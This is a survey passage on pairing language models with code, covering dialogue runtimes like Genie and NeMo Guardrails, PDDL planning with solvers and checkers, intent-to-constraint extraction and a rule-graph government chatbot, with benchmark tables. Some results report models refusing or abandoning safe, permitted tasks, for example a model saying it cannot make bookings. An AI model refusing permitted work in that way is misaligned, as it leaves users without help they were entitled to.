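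| | Bank | Trip | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.9 → 82.1 | 41.7 → 75.9 | 81.7 → 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.8 → 82.5 | 43.8 → 80.5 | 69.8 → 90.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.1 → 82.5 | 42.7 → 83.4 | 82.5 → 92.7 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model, gained the most on average, about 30 points. With Genie, it beat GPT-4 Turbo without Genie on all three tasks. But weaker models did not consistently gain more. GPT-4 Turbo gained about 26 points on average and had the largest gain on any one task, trips, while Llama gained about 23 and hardly improved at trivia. The gains depended more on the task than on the model. All three models did badly at trips when they had to work out the next step themselves, and improved greatly when code did it for them.

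In one respect this is a cleaner test of the runtime than the user study, because the models working alone also received a record of the conversation, along with the rules in plain English and a list of acts to choose from. A missing record therefore cannot explain their low scores. The best version of AnyTOD, an older and smaller model trained on similar conversations, also scored between 5 and 12 points higher when it had the rules as a program.

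In the bank task, Genie scored about 82 with every model, and Joshi and colleagues blame most of the remaining errors on the benchmark. In one conversation, a confused customer ignored a request for a date of birth. Genie asked again, as the rules require. The person playing the bank clerk had asked for the mother's maiden name instead, and the benchmark counts that as the correct response.

### NeMo Guardrails

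Joshi and colleagues considered a second baseline, NVIDIA's toolkit *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which sits between the user and the language model. A language model first reduces each message to a "canonical form", a short phrase that gives its meaning. For example, "How much did the nonfarm payroll rise by?" becomes "ask about headline numbers". This works like an intent, except that the model writes the phrase freely, guided by the developer's examples, and can produce one that the developer never listed. If the phrase matches a flow that the developer has written, code takes the next step from the flow. Otherwise the language model decides the next step. In either case the model then normally writes the reply. When no flow covers a request, the model therefore answers fairly freely, although the developer can add checks on what it writes.

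Rebedea and colleagues tested these parts separately and did not test whether users could complete a task. On 231 banking messages with 77 intents, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, produced exactly the right canonical form for 77%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 38%, because it tended to choose its own wording. Its score rose to 73% when the program also accepted phrases with a similar meaning. A separate check, in which a model judges whether a source text supports an answer, was right 80% of the time.

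The toolkit's hallucination check runs the same question through the model several times and looks for disagreement, on the theory that invented answers vary. The test used 20 questions with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined or hedged on 65% by itself, and the check raised this to 95%. With text-davinci-003, which never declined by itself, the check caught 70%. The test had no ordinary questions, so a system that refused to answer anything would have scored 100%. The check also examines a finished answer, so its results are not evidence that reading the request separately reduces hallucination. Using canonical forms and flows roughly tripled the time and cost of a single call to the model.

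Joshi and colleagues dropped the toolkit after a short trial with GPT-4 Turbo. They wrote two programs for booking a restaurant and tried each with four opening messages, ten times per message. A reply passed if it continued the booking and asked for at least one missing detail.

| Opening message | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to book a restaurant | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Also names the restaurant | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
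| Names the restaurant, time and date | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gives a time and date but no restaurant | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the failed trials, the model typically said that it could not make bookings and recommended contacting the restaurant. The programs worked well only when the customer gave no details up front, but real customers often give some. Joshi and colleagues wrote these programs as their best attempts with a competing product, and NVIDIA's developers might have written better ones.

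### Evidence since the user study

Stanford OVAL's project website, *Genie Worksheets*, says that the formal record reduces hallucinations, but the only user study it reports is the one with 62 people and a 2024 model. Genie has remained in use. Stanford University's *CS 224V Assignment 2* (2025) had students talk to a Genie investment assistant and asked them how often it made up information, but it gives no results. Evidence on 2026 models has to come from tests of other customer-service agents.

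*Lost with a Map* (2026) avoids one weakness of the Genie user study, in which each participant talked to only one system, so an early mistake could change the rest of the conversation. It replayed 911 conversations written by people and compared a language model with and without a "State–Action Controller" at 4,490 points in them. At each point, both versions saw the same conversation and had to produce a database query. When the user had stated all the values the query needed, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries by 27.5 percentage points. The gain was only 7.9 percentage points when the values came from the system's side of the conversation, and 3.8 when they came from a mixture. The researchers did not use the queries to continue the conversations, so the replay cannot show whether users would have completed more tasks.

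## Formal planners: the model translates the problem and a solver solves it

The runtimes in CALM and Genie follow flows or forms that a developer wrote in advance, but some tasks need a new sequence of steps each time, such as rearranging a warehouse or tidying a room with a robot. Classical planners, or solvers, can compute such sequences, but they need a formal description of the problem, which few people can write. A language model can write that description instead. The resulting plans are lists of actions, unlike the text plans used for summaries.

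### Steps that cannot happen

A plan implies that each step will be possible when the robot reaches it. A language model can therefore fabricate by including an action the robot cannot perform or an object that is not there. It can also include a real action at a point when one of its preconditions (the conditions that must hold before the action) is false.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a faulty plan from GPT-4. A robot had to rearrange a tower of five blocks (b5, b3, b4, b2 and b1, from top to bottom) without ever placing two blocks directly on the same block. GPT-4's plan put b3 on b5 in the second step, then also put b2 on b5 in the fourth. All the blocks existed and the robot could move blocks, but the fourth step broke the rule.

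A reader can easily miss such an error, but a program that tracks every block's position will catch it. Most studies count working plans without separating the kinds of false step, so their success rates measure hallucination only indirectly. A plan can also fail because it stops short of the goal, and an inefficient plan may contain nothing false.

### A block-stacking problem in PDDL

Most solvers read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions and is the same for all problems of one kind. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

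In Blocks World, a standard test for planners, a robot arm moves one block at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the arm is not holding it. The domain file contains four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, arm is empty | arm holds X | all three preconditions |
| Put down X | arm holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, arm is empty | arm holds X |
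| Stack X on Y | arm holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, arm is empty | both preconditions |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, arm is empty | arm holds X, Y is clear | all three preconditions |

In an invented problem, block a is on block b, block c stands beside them, and the user wants b on c. The main part of the problem file is:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on a b) (on-table b) (on-table c)
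       (clear a) (clear c) (arm-empty))
(:goal (on b c))
```

A state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment. If s contains all of an action's preconditions, the action produces the new state

s′ = (s − del) ∪ add

where "del" is the set of facts that become false and "add" the set that become true. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal. The arm cannot start by picking up b, because b is not clear. The solver searches the states it can reach and finds a plan with four steps: unstack a from b, put down a, pick up b, stack b on c.

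Most classical planners are sound, meaning every plan they return works, and complete, meaning they find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Many can also find the shortest plan. But these guarantees apply only to the problem as written in the files.

If a language model leaves `(on-table b)` out of the problem file, the arm can never pick up b, so the solver finds no plan and the user learns that something is wrong. If the model instead gets the goal wrong and writes `(on c b)`, the solver returns a valid four-step plan that puts c on top of b, and nothing in its output reveals the misparse.

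### Translate, then solve

Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) tested this division of labour on early language models in *Structured, flexible, and robust*. They first asked people and GPT-3 for everyday plans, such as how to get a sofa onto a roof, and then banned the nouns that people had used in their first answers. Raters preferred the human plans throughout, and the bans hurt GPT-3's plans more than the human ones.

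The researchers chose stacking objects on a table as a test that a program could score. They wrote 100 goals that each involved a common household object. A harder version added one constraint to each goal, and the hardest added four, all of which brought unusual objects into the stack. In the parse-and-solve system, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and code, translated the goal and starting position into PDDL, and a solver looked for a plan. In the comparison system, the language model GPT-Neo wrote the plan itself.

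Parse-and-solve did significantly better at all three levels, and GPT-Neo solved none of the most constrained problems. Constraints also lowered parse-and-solve's score, and Collins and colleagues suggest this may be because Codex struggled to translate unfamiliar goals. However, the baseline was weak, and Codex and GPT-Neo are different models, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the solver.

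LLM+P made a fairer comparison by using GPT-4 on both sides. A person first supplies the domain file and one worked example, which pairs a problem in English with its PDDL translation. The system then takes three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the example and the new problem and writes a problem file.
2. Fast Downward, a widely used solver, searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
3. GPT-4 puts the plan into English, or a robot carries it out.

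Liu and colleagues tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks with a working plan. When GPT-4 planned alone, it was also given a worked example.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
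| Building structures that the robot climbs | 0% | 20% |
| Replacing flat tyres | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 alone solved 24 of the 140 tasks, and LLM+P solved 97. When the solver had to find the shortest plan, it often ran out of time, and it found one for only 20% of the cocktail tasks and 10% of the tyre tasks.

Most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In the tile domain, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the solver found no plan. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved nothing in any domain. GPT-4's file for the five-block tower shows why. It left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table and used an invented term, `empty`, where the domain file has `arm-empty`. The model was still fabricating, but in a file that a program could reject.

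The researchers also tried LLM+P on a real robot, which had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. LLM+P's plan had a cost of 22 and threw away the can on the way to the pantry. GPT-4's own plan was longer, with a cost of 31, because it delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, but it contained no false step.

### Propose, then check

In the opposite order, the language model proposes a plan and a program rejects it if it is bad. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues for this design. For PDDL problems, the checker is VAL, a program that tests whether each action in the plan is possible and whether the last state meets the goal. If VAL finds a fault, another program passes the criticism to the model, which tries again.

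A 2024 paper reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of 600 Blocks World problems. It cites an earlier experiment in which feedback from VAL, a plan checker, raised a language model's success to 82% in Blocks World and 70% in a delivery domain within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised Blocks World by renaming its actions and objects, success reached only about 10%. The model could rarely guess a workable plan, and the system returned only plans that VAL had passed, so most problems went unanswered rather than receiving a fabricated plan.

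The checker has to be a separate program. When GPT-4 checked its own answers to puzzles similar to map colouring, the results got worse, because it rejected correct answers and went on to give wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues object that using a language model only as a translator wastes the model's knowledge. It also limits the system to problems that the solver's language can express. Checkers are easier to combine than solvers, so a travel planner can have one for the budget, one for the timetable and one for the variety of sights. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.7% on a travel benchmark with the best existing prompts, and adding such checkers raised performance about sixfold.

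Translating the problem first lets a solver search systematically, without relying on the model to find a good plan. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a solver can use orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can handle. This is a strong reason to translate when planning for a robot with a fixed set of actions, but proposing plans and checking them seems better suited to a holiday, where many of the requirements are matters of taste.

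Both orders require a correct description of the problem. VAL needs the same two files as a solver, and in benchmark tests these files come with the problem. If a language model writes `(on c b)` for a user who wants b on c, VAL will accept a plan that builds the wrong stack.

### A valid file for the wrong problem

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often translations go wrong in this way. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct problem files for Blocks World, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and robots that paint tiles. Some descriptions state every fact, such as which block is on which, while others summarise, for example by asking the robot to turn every tower upside down.

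One goal can be written correctly in many ways, so the benchmark's program compares the two files as graphs rather than word by word. Each graph has a node for every object and every fact, with lines between them. The program adds any facts that must be true whenever the goal is met, then looks for a way to match the objects that makes the two graphs identical.

| GPT-4o's problem files | Share |
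|---|---|
| In valid PDDL | 96.1% |
| Solvable | 94.4% |
| Correct | 24.8% |

A test that checked only whether the solver found a plan would have passed nearly all these files, although about three quarters of the solvable ones were wrong. Some errors were technical. The models often gave objects a type, such as "block", in domains that do not use types, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored these errors. GPT-4o's score of 24.8% therefore understates how often it got the task itself right. Extra training helped the open Gemma 2 models, but the best of them got only 34.2% right.

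In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked whether more checks would close the gap. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each problem file. Programs then checked its syntax, compared its terms with the domain file, ran a solver and validated the plan. Finally, GPT-4.1-mini compared the file with the English description. If any check failed, the model received the criticism and could revise the file up to twice. The table shows the results when the prompt included a worked example.

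| Problems | Passed every check | Matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench: blocks, balls and tiles | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| AutoPlanBench: depots, deliveries and satellites | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Problems with durations or quantities | 73.3% | 6.7% |

Durations and quantities caused the largest gap. Common faults were missing starting values and a missing statement of what the plan should minimise. Without that statement, a solver can still return a plan, but the plan may reach the goal inefficiently. The comparison with the reference is strict, though, so some files that failed it may still be faithful to the description. On the second AutoPlanBench set, the checks instead rejected many files that matched the reference, and repairs lowered the share of matching files from 71.7% to 65.0%.

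Only one check, made by a language model, compared the file with the user's words, and it was the weak point. The researchers examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the model had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Rosa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found the same general pattern. Many files passed the checks, but their agreement with the references was less consistent.

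Training a translator on whether the solver can solve its files could make matters worse. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that a model can weaken the goal or drop a constraint and still produce a solvable file. It proposes measuring a "drift rate", the share of solvable files that do not preserve the original task.

Short descriptions of large problems are another source of error. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most benchmarks describe a problem fact by fact, so the translator can work line by line. A warehouse manager would more likely refer to "the first 10,000 carts", which the translator has to expand into thousands of lines of PDDL. On descriptions like this, even the strongest models tested lost more than half their accuracy in some domains.

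To fix this, the researchers had the model write a short Python program that generates the problem file. The strongest models then translated every problem in the main test correctly. Weaker models improved but could still misread the pattern. In a domain where children wait at different tables for sandwiches, all the errors the researchers examined from one weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, were in the code that assigned children to tables. A solver given one of the resulting files would plan deliveries to the wrong tables.

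### Models that plan without a solver

Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems, created for the study in eight domains from a planning competition. VAL checked the models' plans, and each solver had 30 minutes per problem. In a second test, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a solver. The study has since been extended to a 2026 model.

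| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best solver | 234 | 234 |

The gap in the number of problems solved has closed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead comes from particular domains. It solved 44 of the 45 sandwich problems, while the best solver for that domain solved 31. It solved 16 of the planetary rover problems, while the best solver solved 34.

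Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But in the four domains it never recognised, the random names reduced the total number of problems it solved by only seven, so memory of familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success.

Unlike a solver, which returns no plan when it fails, a language model may return an invalid one. Gemini 3.1 Pro found no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, so its plans still need a checker. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the solvers run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Solvers also still have a decisive advantage when the task demands the shortest plan.

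All of these problems were already in PDDL, so the experiment did not test whether the models could understand a request in English. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Blocks World problems of up to 100 blocks. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B each solved 20% or less of the 30-block problems when they planned directly. When Gemini 3 Flash instead translated the problems for a solver, it scored 100% even with 100 blocks.

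The two studies used different models and prompts, which may account for much of the difference in direct planning. The solver often failed to finish on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a translation as a success if it matched the reference file, whether or not the solver had produced a plan. Their result is good evidence that a strong model can copy a long, explicit description into PDDL, but weaker evidence that the combined system would have produced a plan in time.

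Translation may also save less computing than it seems to. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that reasoning models asked only to write the formal problem may also work on solving it. This duplicates the solver's work, and the duplication grows on hard problems, where a solver should help most. As models improve, a written problem file still has the advantage that a person or program can inspect it. A model that plans directly may misread the request without leaving a separate record of how it interpreted it.

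### What each part of a hybrid planner adds

Two papers from 2026 tested which parts of their systems mattered by switching parts off. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for household robots that follows the propose-and-check order. A language model suggests a plan, and a logic program checks it against safety rules and a description of the room. If the plan would put a metal pot in a running microwave, for example, the program returns an explanation that metal in a microwave causes sparks, and the model tries again. If the description lacks a necessary fact, the system asks the user for it.

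| | Plans with a hazardous action | Goals achieved | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| Model with the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Checker that only rejects | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Checker that explains | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Giving the model the rules accounted for most of the improvement in safety and about two thirds of the improvement in goals achieved. The checker removed the remaining hazards. Its explanations mattered more for usefulness than for safety, because a model given only a rejection, without the reason, abandoned many tasks it could have completed. In another setup, a model that reasoned step by step and received the checker's diagnosis did about as well as the full system, with no hazardous actions and 76.8% of goals achieved. The diagnosis therefore seems to matter more than repeated rounds of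 checking.

These figures measure danger rather than hallucination, since putting a metal pot in a microwave is dangerous but possible for a robot. The zero rate also depends on the description of the room, which people checked by hand for this test. The system's own camera-based descriptions were 76.3% accurate in a separate test. With a weaker language model, 1.3% of plans contained a hazardous action despite the checker.

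Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, measured something closer to hallucination. An agent that plans step by step has to predict what each action will change. If it wrongly assumes that a door has opened, it may spend several more steps trying to walk through it. Their system adds a small neural network, trained on the actual effects of actions in the test environment, that predicts which actions are possible and what they will change. The language model receives these predictions and has to revise its own if the two differ too much.

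Most of the results come from a simulator that imitates the choices and mistakes of GPT-4o-mini:

| | Impossible actions | Wrong predictions about the state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17.0% | 20.5% | 64.9% |
| Told only which actions are possible | 8.7% | 19.2% | 66.0% |
| Told only what will change | 12.3% | 12.1% | 70.3% |
| Full system without the revision step | 8.7% | 10.8% | 77.2% |
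| Full system | 6.5% | 7.9% | 83.8% |

Each kind of information mainly reduced the matching kind of error. Blocking impossible actions alone did little to reduce the agent's false beliefs or increase the number of tasks it finished. However, the network had learned from the environment's true behaviour, so the full system had better information as well as more structure.

When Song and Cai ran the real GPT-4o-mini on the same four kinds of task, adding the network reduced wrong predictions from 17.6% to 3.5% and increased the text processed by about 20%. Task success was 100% with and without the network, so the wrong predictions had not stopped the agent from finishing. The 100% figure counts only completed runs, and elsewhere the paper gives success rates of 75.5% and 79.5% for live runs on one of the four benchmarks. On a harder task, following links through a database of facts, success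 rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, but wrong predictions fell only from 88.8% to 79.7% and the agent used about 75% more text.

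## Requests turned into checked constraints: cloud operations and public services

A planner's problem file must describe a whole situation. Many requests need much less, perhaps a location and a number, and a program can check these values before anything acts on them. Two systems from 2026 use a language model to extract such values from people's own words. One is for operators of cloud software, the other for citizens asking about government rules.

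### From an operator's sentence to a list of constraints

*Intent Engine* (Islam and Calheiros, 2026) describes a system that takes an operator's sentence about where a piece of software should run. The system turns the sentence into service-level objectives, which are precise constraints such as "memory utilisation at most 60%". Other software, which requires constraints in this form, then chooses the machine. The test cluster has four small computers at "the edge", meaning close to users, and two rented servers in the cloud.

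In one of the paper's examples, the operator wants a service to run at the edge, on the machine with the lowest memory utilisation. The system handles the request in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the constraints in a fixed format. It records "edge" as the location and "lowest" for memory utilisation, with the number left blank. The prompt tells it not to invent numbers, or a location that the operator did not name.
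2. Code compares each constraint with a list of nine supported capabilities and their units. It rejects the whole request if a capability is missing from the list, or if two constraints conflict, such as a minimum above the maximum.
3. Code standardises the names and units and marks the blank number for lookup.
4. A search finds relevant readings in the monitoring records, which the system updates every ten minutes. The language model uses them to fill in the number, 34.271%.
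5. Code checks the format, units and completeness of the result: location edge, memory utilisation at most 34.271%.

### Invented constraints, wrong values and broken formats

Islam and Calheiros count three kinds of hallucination. An unsupported constraint has no basis in the request. A value error is a wrong or missing value in a constraint that is otherwise right. A schema violation breaks the required format, for example with an invalid unit. A response can count once in each category, and the total is the sum of the three rates, so it can reach 3 and is not a percentage of responses. The definition is broad enough to include errors that present nothing false as fact, such as a missing number.

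The test used 716 requests and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The baselines used the same model with a single prompt, which included the cluster's readings when a request needed them. "Zero-shot" prompts contain instructions only, "few-shot" prompts add six worked examples, and "chain-of-thought" prompts ask the model to reason step by step.

| | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, chain-of-thought | Few-shot | Few-shot, chain-of-thought | Intent Engine |
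|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported constraints | 0.3045 | 0.3184 | 0.1536 | 0.1341 | 0.0084 |
| Wrong or missing values | 0.1955 | 0.2249 | 0.2598 | 0.2612 | 0.0768 |
| Schema violations | 0.1006 | 0.0852 | 0.0014 | 0.0056 | 0.0042 |
| Total | 0.6006 | 0.6285 | 0.4148 | 0.4008 | 0.0894 |

Intent Engine reduced total errors by 85% compared with zero-shot prompting. Responses with an unsupported constraint fell from 218 to 6, and those with a schema violation fell from 72 to 3. Value errors fell less, from 140 to 55, and make up most of the remaining errors.

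Six examples in the prompt reduced schema violations to one, so the pipeline was not necessary for a correct format. Its clearest advantage is in reducing unsupported constraints, which still appeared in 96 responses from the best baseline. The examples raised value errors from 140 to 186, possibly because the measure counts a wrong value only when the rest of the constraint is right.

Part of the gain comes from rejecting faulty requests. Of the 716 requests, 195 are faulty, such as one for "the lowest carbon footprint", which the system cannot measure. Accepting a faulty request produces constraints with no basis. Intent Engine rejected 192 of them, and the three it accepted were all contradictory. Its published checking rules combine "edge" and "cloud" into "both", so they would not catch a contradictory request that needs one machine to be in both places.

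Rejecting valid requests would also lower the total, but Islam and Calheiros do not report how many of the 521 valid requests Intent Engine rejected. It rejected none of the 137 with a single constraint, since it made no errors on them. It may have rejected some of the other 384, but widespread over-rejection is unlikely because overall accuracy on valid requests rose.

### Why wrong values are harder to remove

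A program can check a location against a short list, but it can't check a percentage in the same way because any number from 0 to 100 is permissible. The hardest values in this test were those the system had to look up, such as the lowest memory utilisation. When Islam and Calheiros switched the lookup off, the F1 score for these constraints was zero, as one would expect. With the lookup on, it rose only to between 62 and 71 out of 100, depending on the complexity of the request.

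Ordinary code can easily find the lowest of a few readings. But in Intent Engine, a search first selects the readings and a language model writes the final number, so either step can introduce an error. The paper does not report which step caused the error.

The researchers also passed the constraints to a program that chooses a machine, using 399 valid requests for which a suitable machine existed. The program found no machine in about 117 cases with constraints from the best baseline and in 3 with those from Intent Engine. It chose an unsuitable machine in about 6 cases with the baseline and 5 with Intent Engine. The pipeline removed nearly all the failures that an operator would notice at once, but hardly changed the number that could go unnoticed.

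Other tests of structured output also show that models follow a format more reliably than they fill it in correctly. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models answer questions by filling in a set format from a supplied text. GPT-5.4 followed the format in over 99.9% of its responses to ordinary text, but only 82.5% of its values exactly matched the reference. The best model reached 83.0%. When the provider enforced the format for three models working from meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Exact matching somewhat exaggerates the errors because it marks "United States" wrong where the reference has "American". The researchers also ranked a model of their own.

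In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses PDF documents, 90% of outputs had a valid format but only 12.5% passed the content check. Models can also fail to produce a valid format for long forms, as all the frontier models tested did for a financial form with 369 fields.

### A better prompt without the pipeline

*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested ten open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on the same 716 requests. Each model received a single prompt with the full set of readings, and no pipeline was used. Some versions of the prompt added three examples and an instruction to reason first. The table gives F1 on the valid requests.

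| Model | Best single prompt | Intent Engine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.8 | 94.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 77.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, prompts by Ahmed and colleagues | 92.9 | – |
| Gemma-4-E4B, prompts by Ahmed and colleagues | 94.3 | – |

Two small models matched or nearly matched the full pipeline's best result. Better prompts probably explain much of this. With instructions alone, Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.8, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, scored 33.3 with Islam and Calheiros's instructions. Ahmed and colleagues told the models to return an empty list for a faulty request, which the earlier zero-shot prompt does not appear to do. The original baselines were therefore weak. Neither team ran GPT-4.1 mini with the better prompt, so the pipeline's own contribution is unknown. A parser using only handwritten rules scored 66.6, so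 the language model clearly helps with reading the requests.

Ahmed and colleagues also define hallucination more narrowly, as a requirement or value that neither the request nor the readings support. They treat a blank value or an error in the last digit as an ordinary mistake. By this definition, Gemma-4-E4B hallucinated in 0.8% of its responses and Qwen3.5-4B in 1.3%, when they had examples and reasoned first. These rates are not comparable with Intent Engine's total of 0.0894.

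Looked-up values were again the weak point. The four Qwen and Gemma models scored between 69 and 74 on them, close to Intent Engine's 62 to 71. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B found the machine with the lowest memory utilisation but gave its storage figure (18.0%) instead of its memory figure (34.27%). Ahmed and colleagues recommend checking such values with ordinary code.

The best of the small models rejected 191 of the 195 faulty requests, almost as many as Intent Engine. None of the ten models rejected a valid request when run without step-by-step reasoning. With it, the most cautious model rejected 6.9% of valid requests, while two of the stronger models still rejected none.

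All these scores depend on rather tidy test data. Llama 3.3 70B, which neither team tested, wrote 500 of the requests, and Islam and Calheiros based the other 216 on their own cluster. Every request is a short line about the same six machines at one moment. Ahmed and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5.5 reword each request in three ways: with small talk added, in a different order, and as a hurried list with typos. They tested these versions on four models with four prompts each. The share of faulty requests that were rejected fell in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

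Nobody has tested Intent Engine on the reworded requests, but its code checks might help with them. The small models wrote down both halves of the contradiction in 363 of their answers to contradictory requests. Code can detect two incompatible limits however the operator worded them, provided the model extracts both. More often, the models kept one readable part of a faulty request and dropped the rest, which leaves no contradiction for the code to detect.

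The pipeline may also be useful for large clusters. Putting the readings for 1,000 machines in a single prompt would take about 500,000 tokens, while Intent Engine's search keeps the text to about 2,000 tokens. However, Islam and Calheiros measured only prompt length, and a search that returns eight passages could miss the relevant machine.

### A government chatbot that follows a graph of rules

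*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for public services in Denmark. The prototype tells people what to do after close contact with someone who has Covid-19. The researchers are also working on an assistant for study grants for students with disabilities.

The rules are in a Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph, where boxes are activities and arrows show how one activity affects another. In the grants process, once a case manager has asked an applicant for more medical information, the case manager must set a deadline. The applicant can then send the information or ask for an extension. If the deadline passes first, the graph removes both options. The graph also records what has happened in each case, what still has to happen, and which activities currently apply. A program called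 a rule engine uses this to work out which steps are possible.

In the Covid-19 chatbot, the activities are questions to the citizen. Chalkidis and colleagues set out three ways to build such an assistant:

| | Chooses the next question | Interprets the answer | Decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely symbolic | rule engine | nothing to interpret: the citizen picks an option | rule engine |
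| Purely neural | language model | language model | language model |
| Hybrid | rule engine | language model, unless the citizen picks an option | rule engine |

The symbolic version is essentially an online form. It cannot misread an answer, but citizens have to fit their situation into its categories and cannot ask what a question means. The neural version searches the official guidance and writes a reply from what it finds. People can use their own words, but the search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may say things the passage doesn't support. Even when the reply is true, the model may not have applied the rules in the required order.

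In the hybrid, the rule engine selects a question, such as whether the citizen lives with the infected person. In the paper's example, a citizen answers, "No way, it is my neighbor". The language model receives this answer, the open questions and the values each question allows, and returns "No". Code checks that the value is of a permitted type, and the engine updates the case and selects the next question. The engine also produces the conclusion, so the language model has no opportunity to invent advice.

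This design guarantees that a conversation never skips a required step or reaches a conclusion the graph does not permit. The conclusion is right for the citizen only if the graph matches the official guidance and the model has read the answers correctly. Suppose the chatbot asks about physical contact and the citizen writes "not since Monday". If the model records "No", the engine will accept the value and correctly apply the rules for somebody who had no contact. The prototype's interpreter gives no confidence score, so the program cannot identify doubtful readings.

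The citizen has to catch such errors. The chatbot shows its interpretation under each answer, with a pencil icon for correcting it. If the model also infers an answer to a later question, the chatbot asks the citizen to confirm that answer before using it. An answer to the current question takes effect immediately, which protects the citizen less than a confirmation question that states the values, as Genie's should.

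People also have to translate the guidance into a graph. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that graphs with more than 20 to 30 activities become hard to understand and manage, and that current tools for drafting graphs from text capture only the basic elements.

The paper demonstrates a working prototype but reports no measurements. It does not compare the three versions on accuracy, misread answers or ease of use, and it does not test whether citizens notice a wrong interpretation. The researchers plan to use invented cases reviewed by case workers because privacy rules prevent them from using real conversations.

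### Measurements of similar designs

A rule engine is only an advantage if it applies rules more reliably than a language model would. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this with rules that contain exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 cases about an invented law on spacecraft. By April, under the same model name, it got only about one wrong. Aethis, the company behind the study, makes a competing rule engine that matched the expected answer in all 225 of the study's cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the engine carries out rules written for those cases. Its more lasting advantage is that its answers do not change when a provider updates a model.

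In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) tested whole conversations. In their hybrid, rules choose each question, one language model words it, and another judges whether the reply answers it. They compared the hybrid with a model that had the rules in its prompt and ran the interview itself. The artificial interviews had 4 to 96 questions.

| Questions in the interview | Correct decisions by the model alone |
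|---|---|
| Up to 48 | at least 58 of 60 at each length |
| 64 | 39 of 60 |
| 96 | 31 of 60 |

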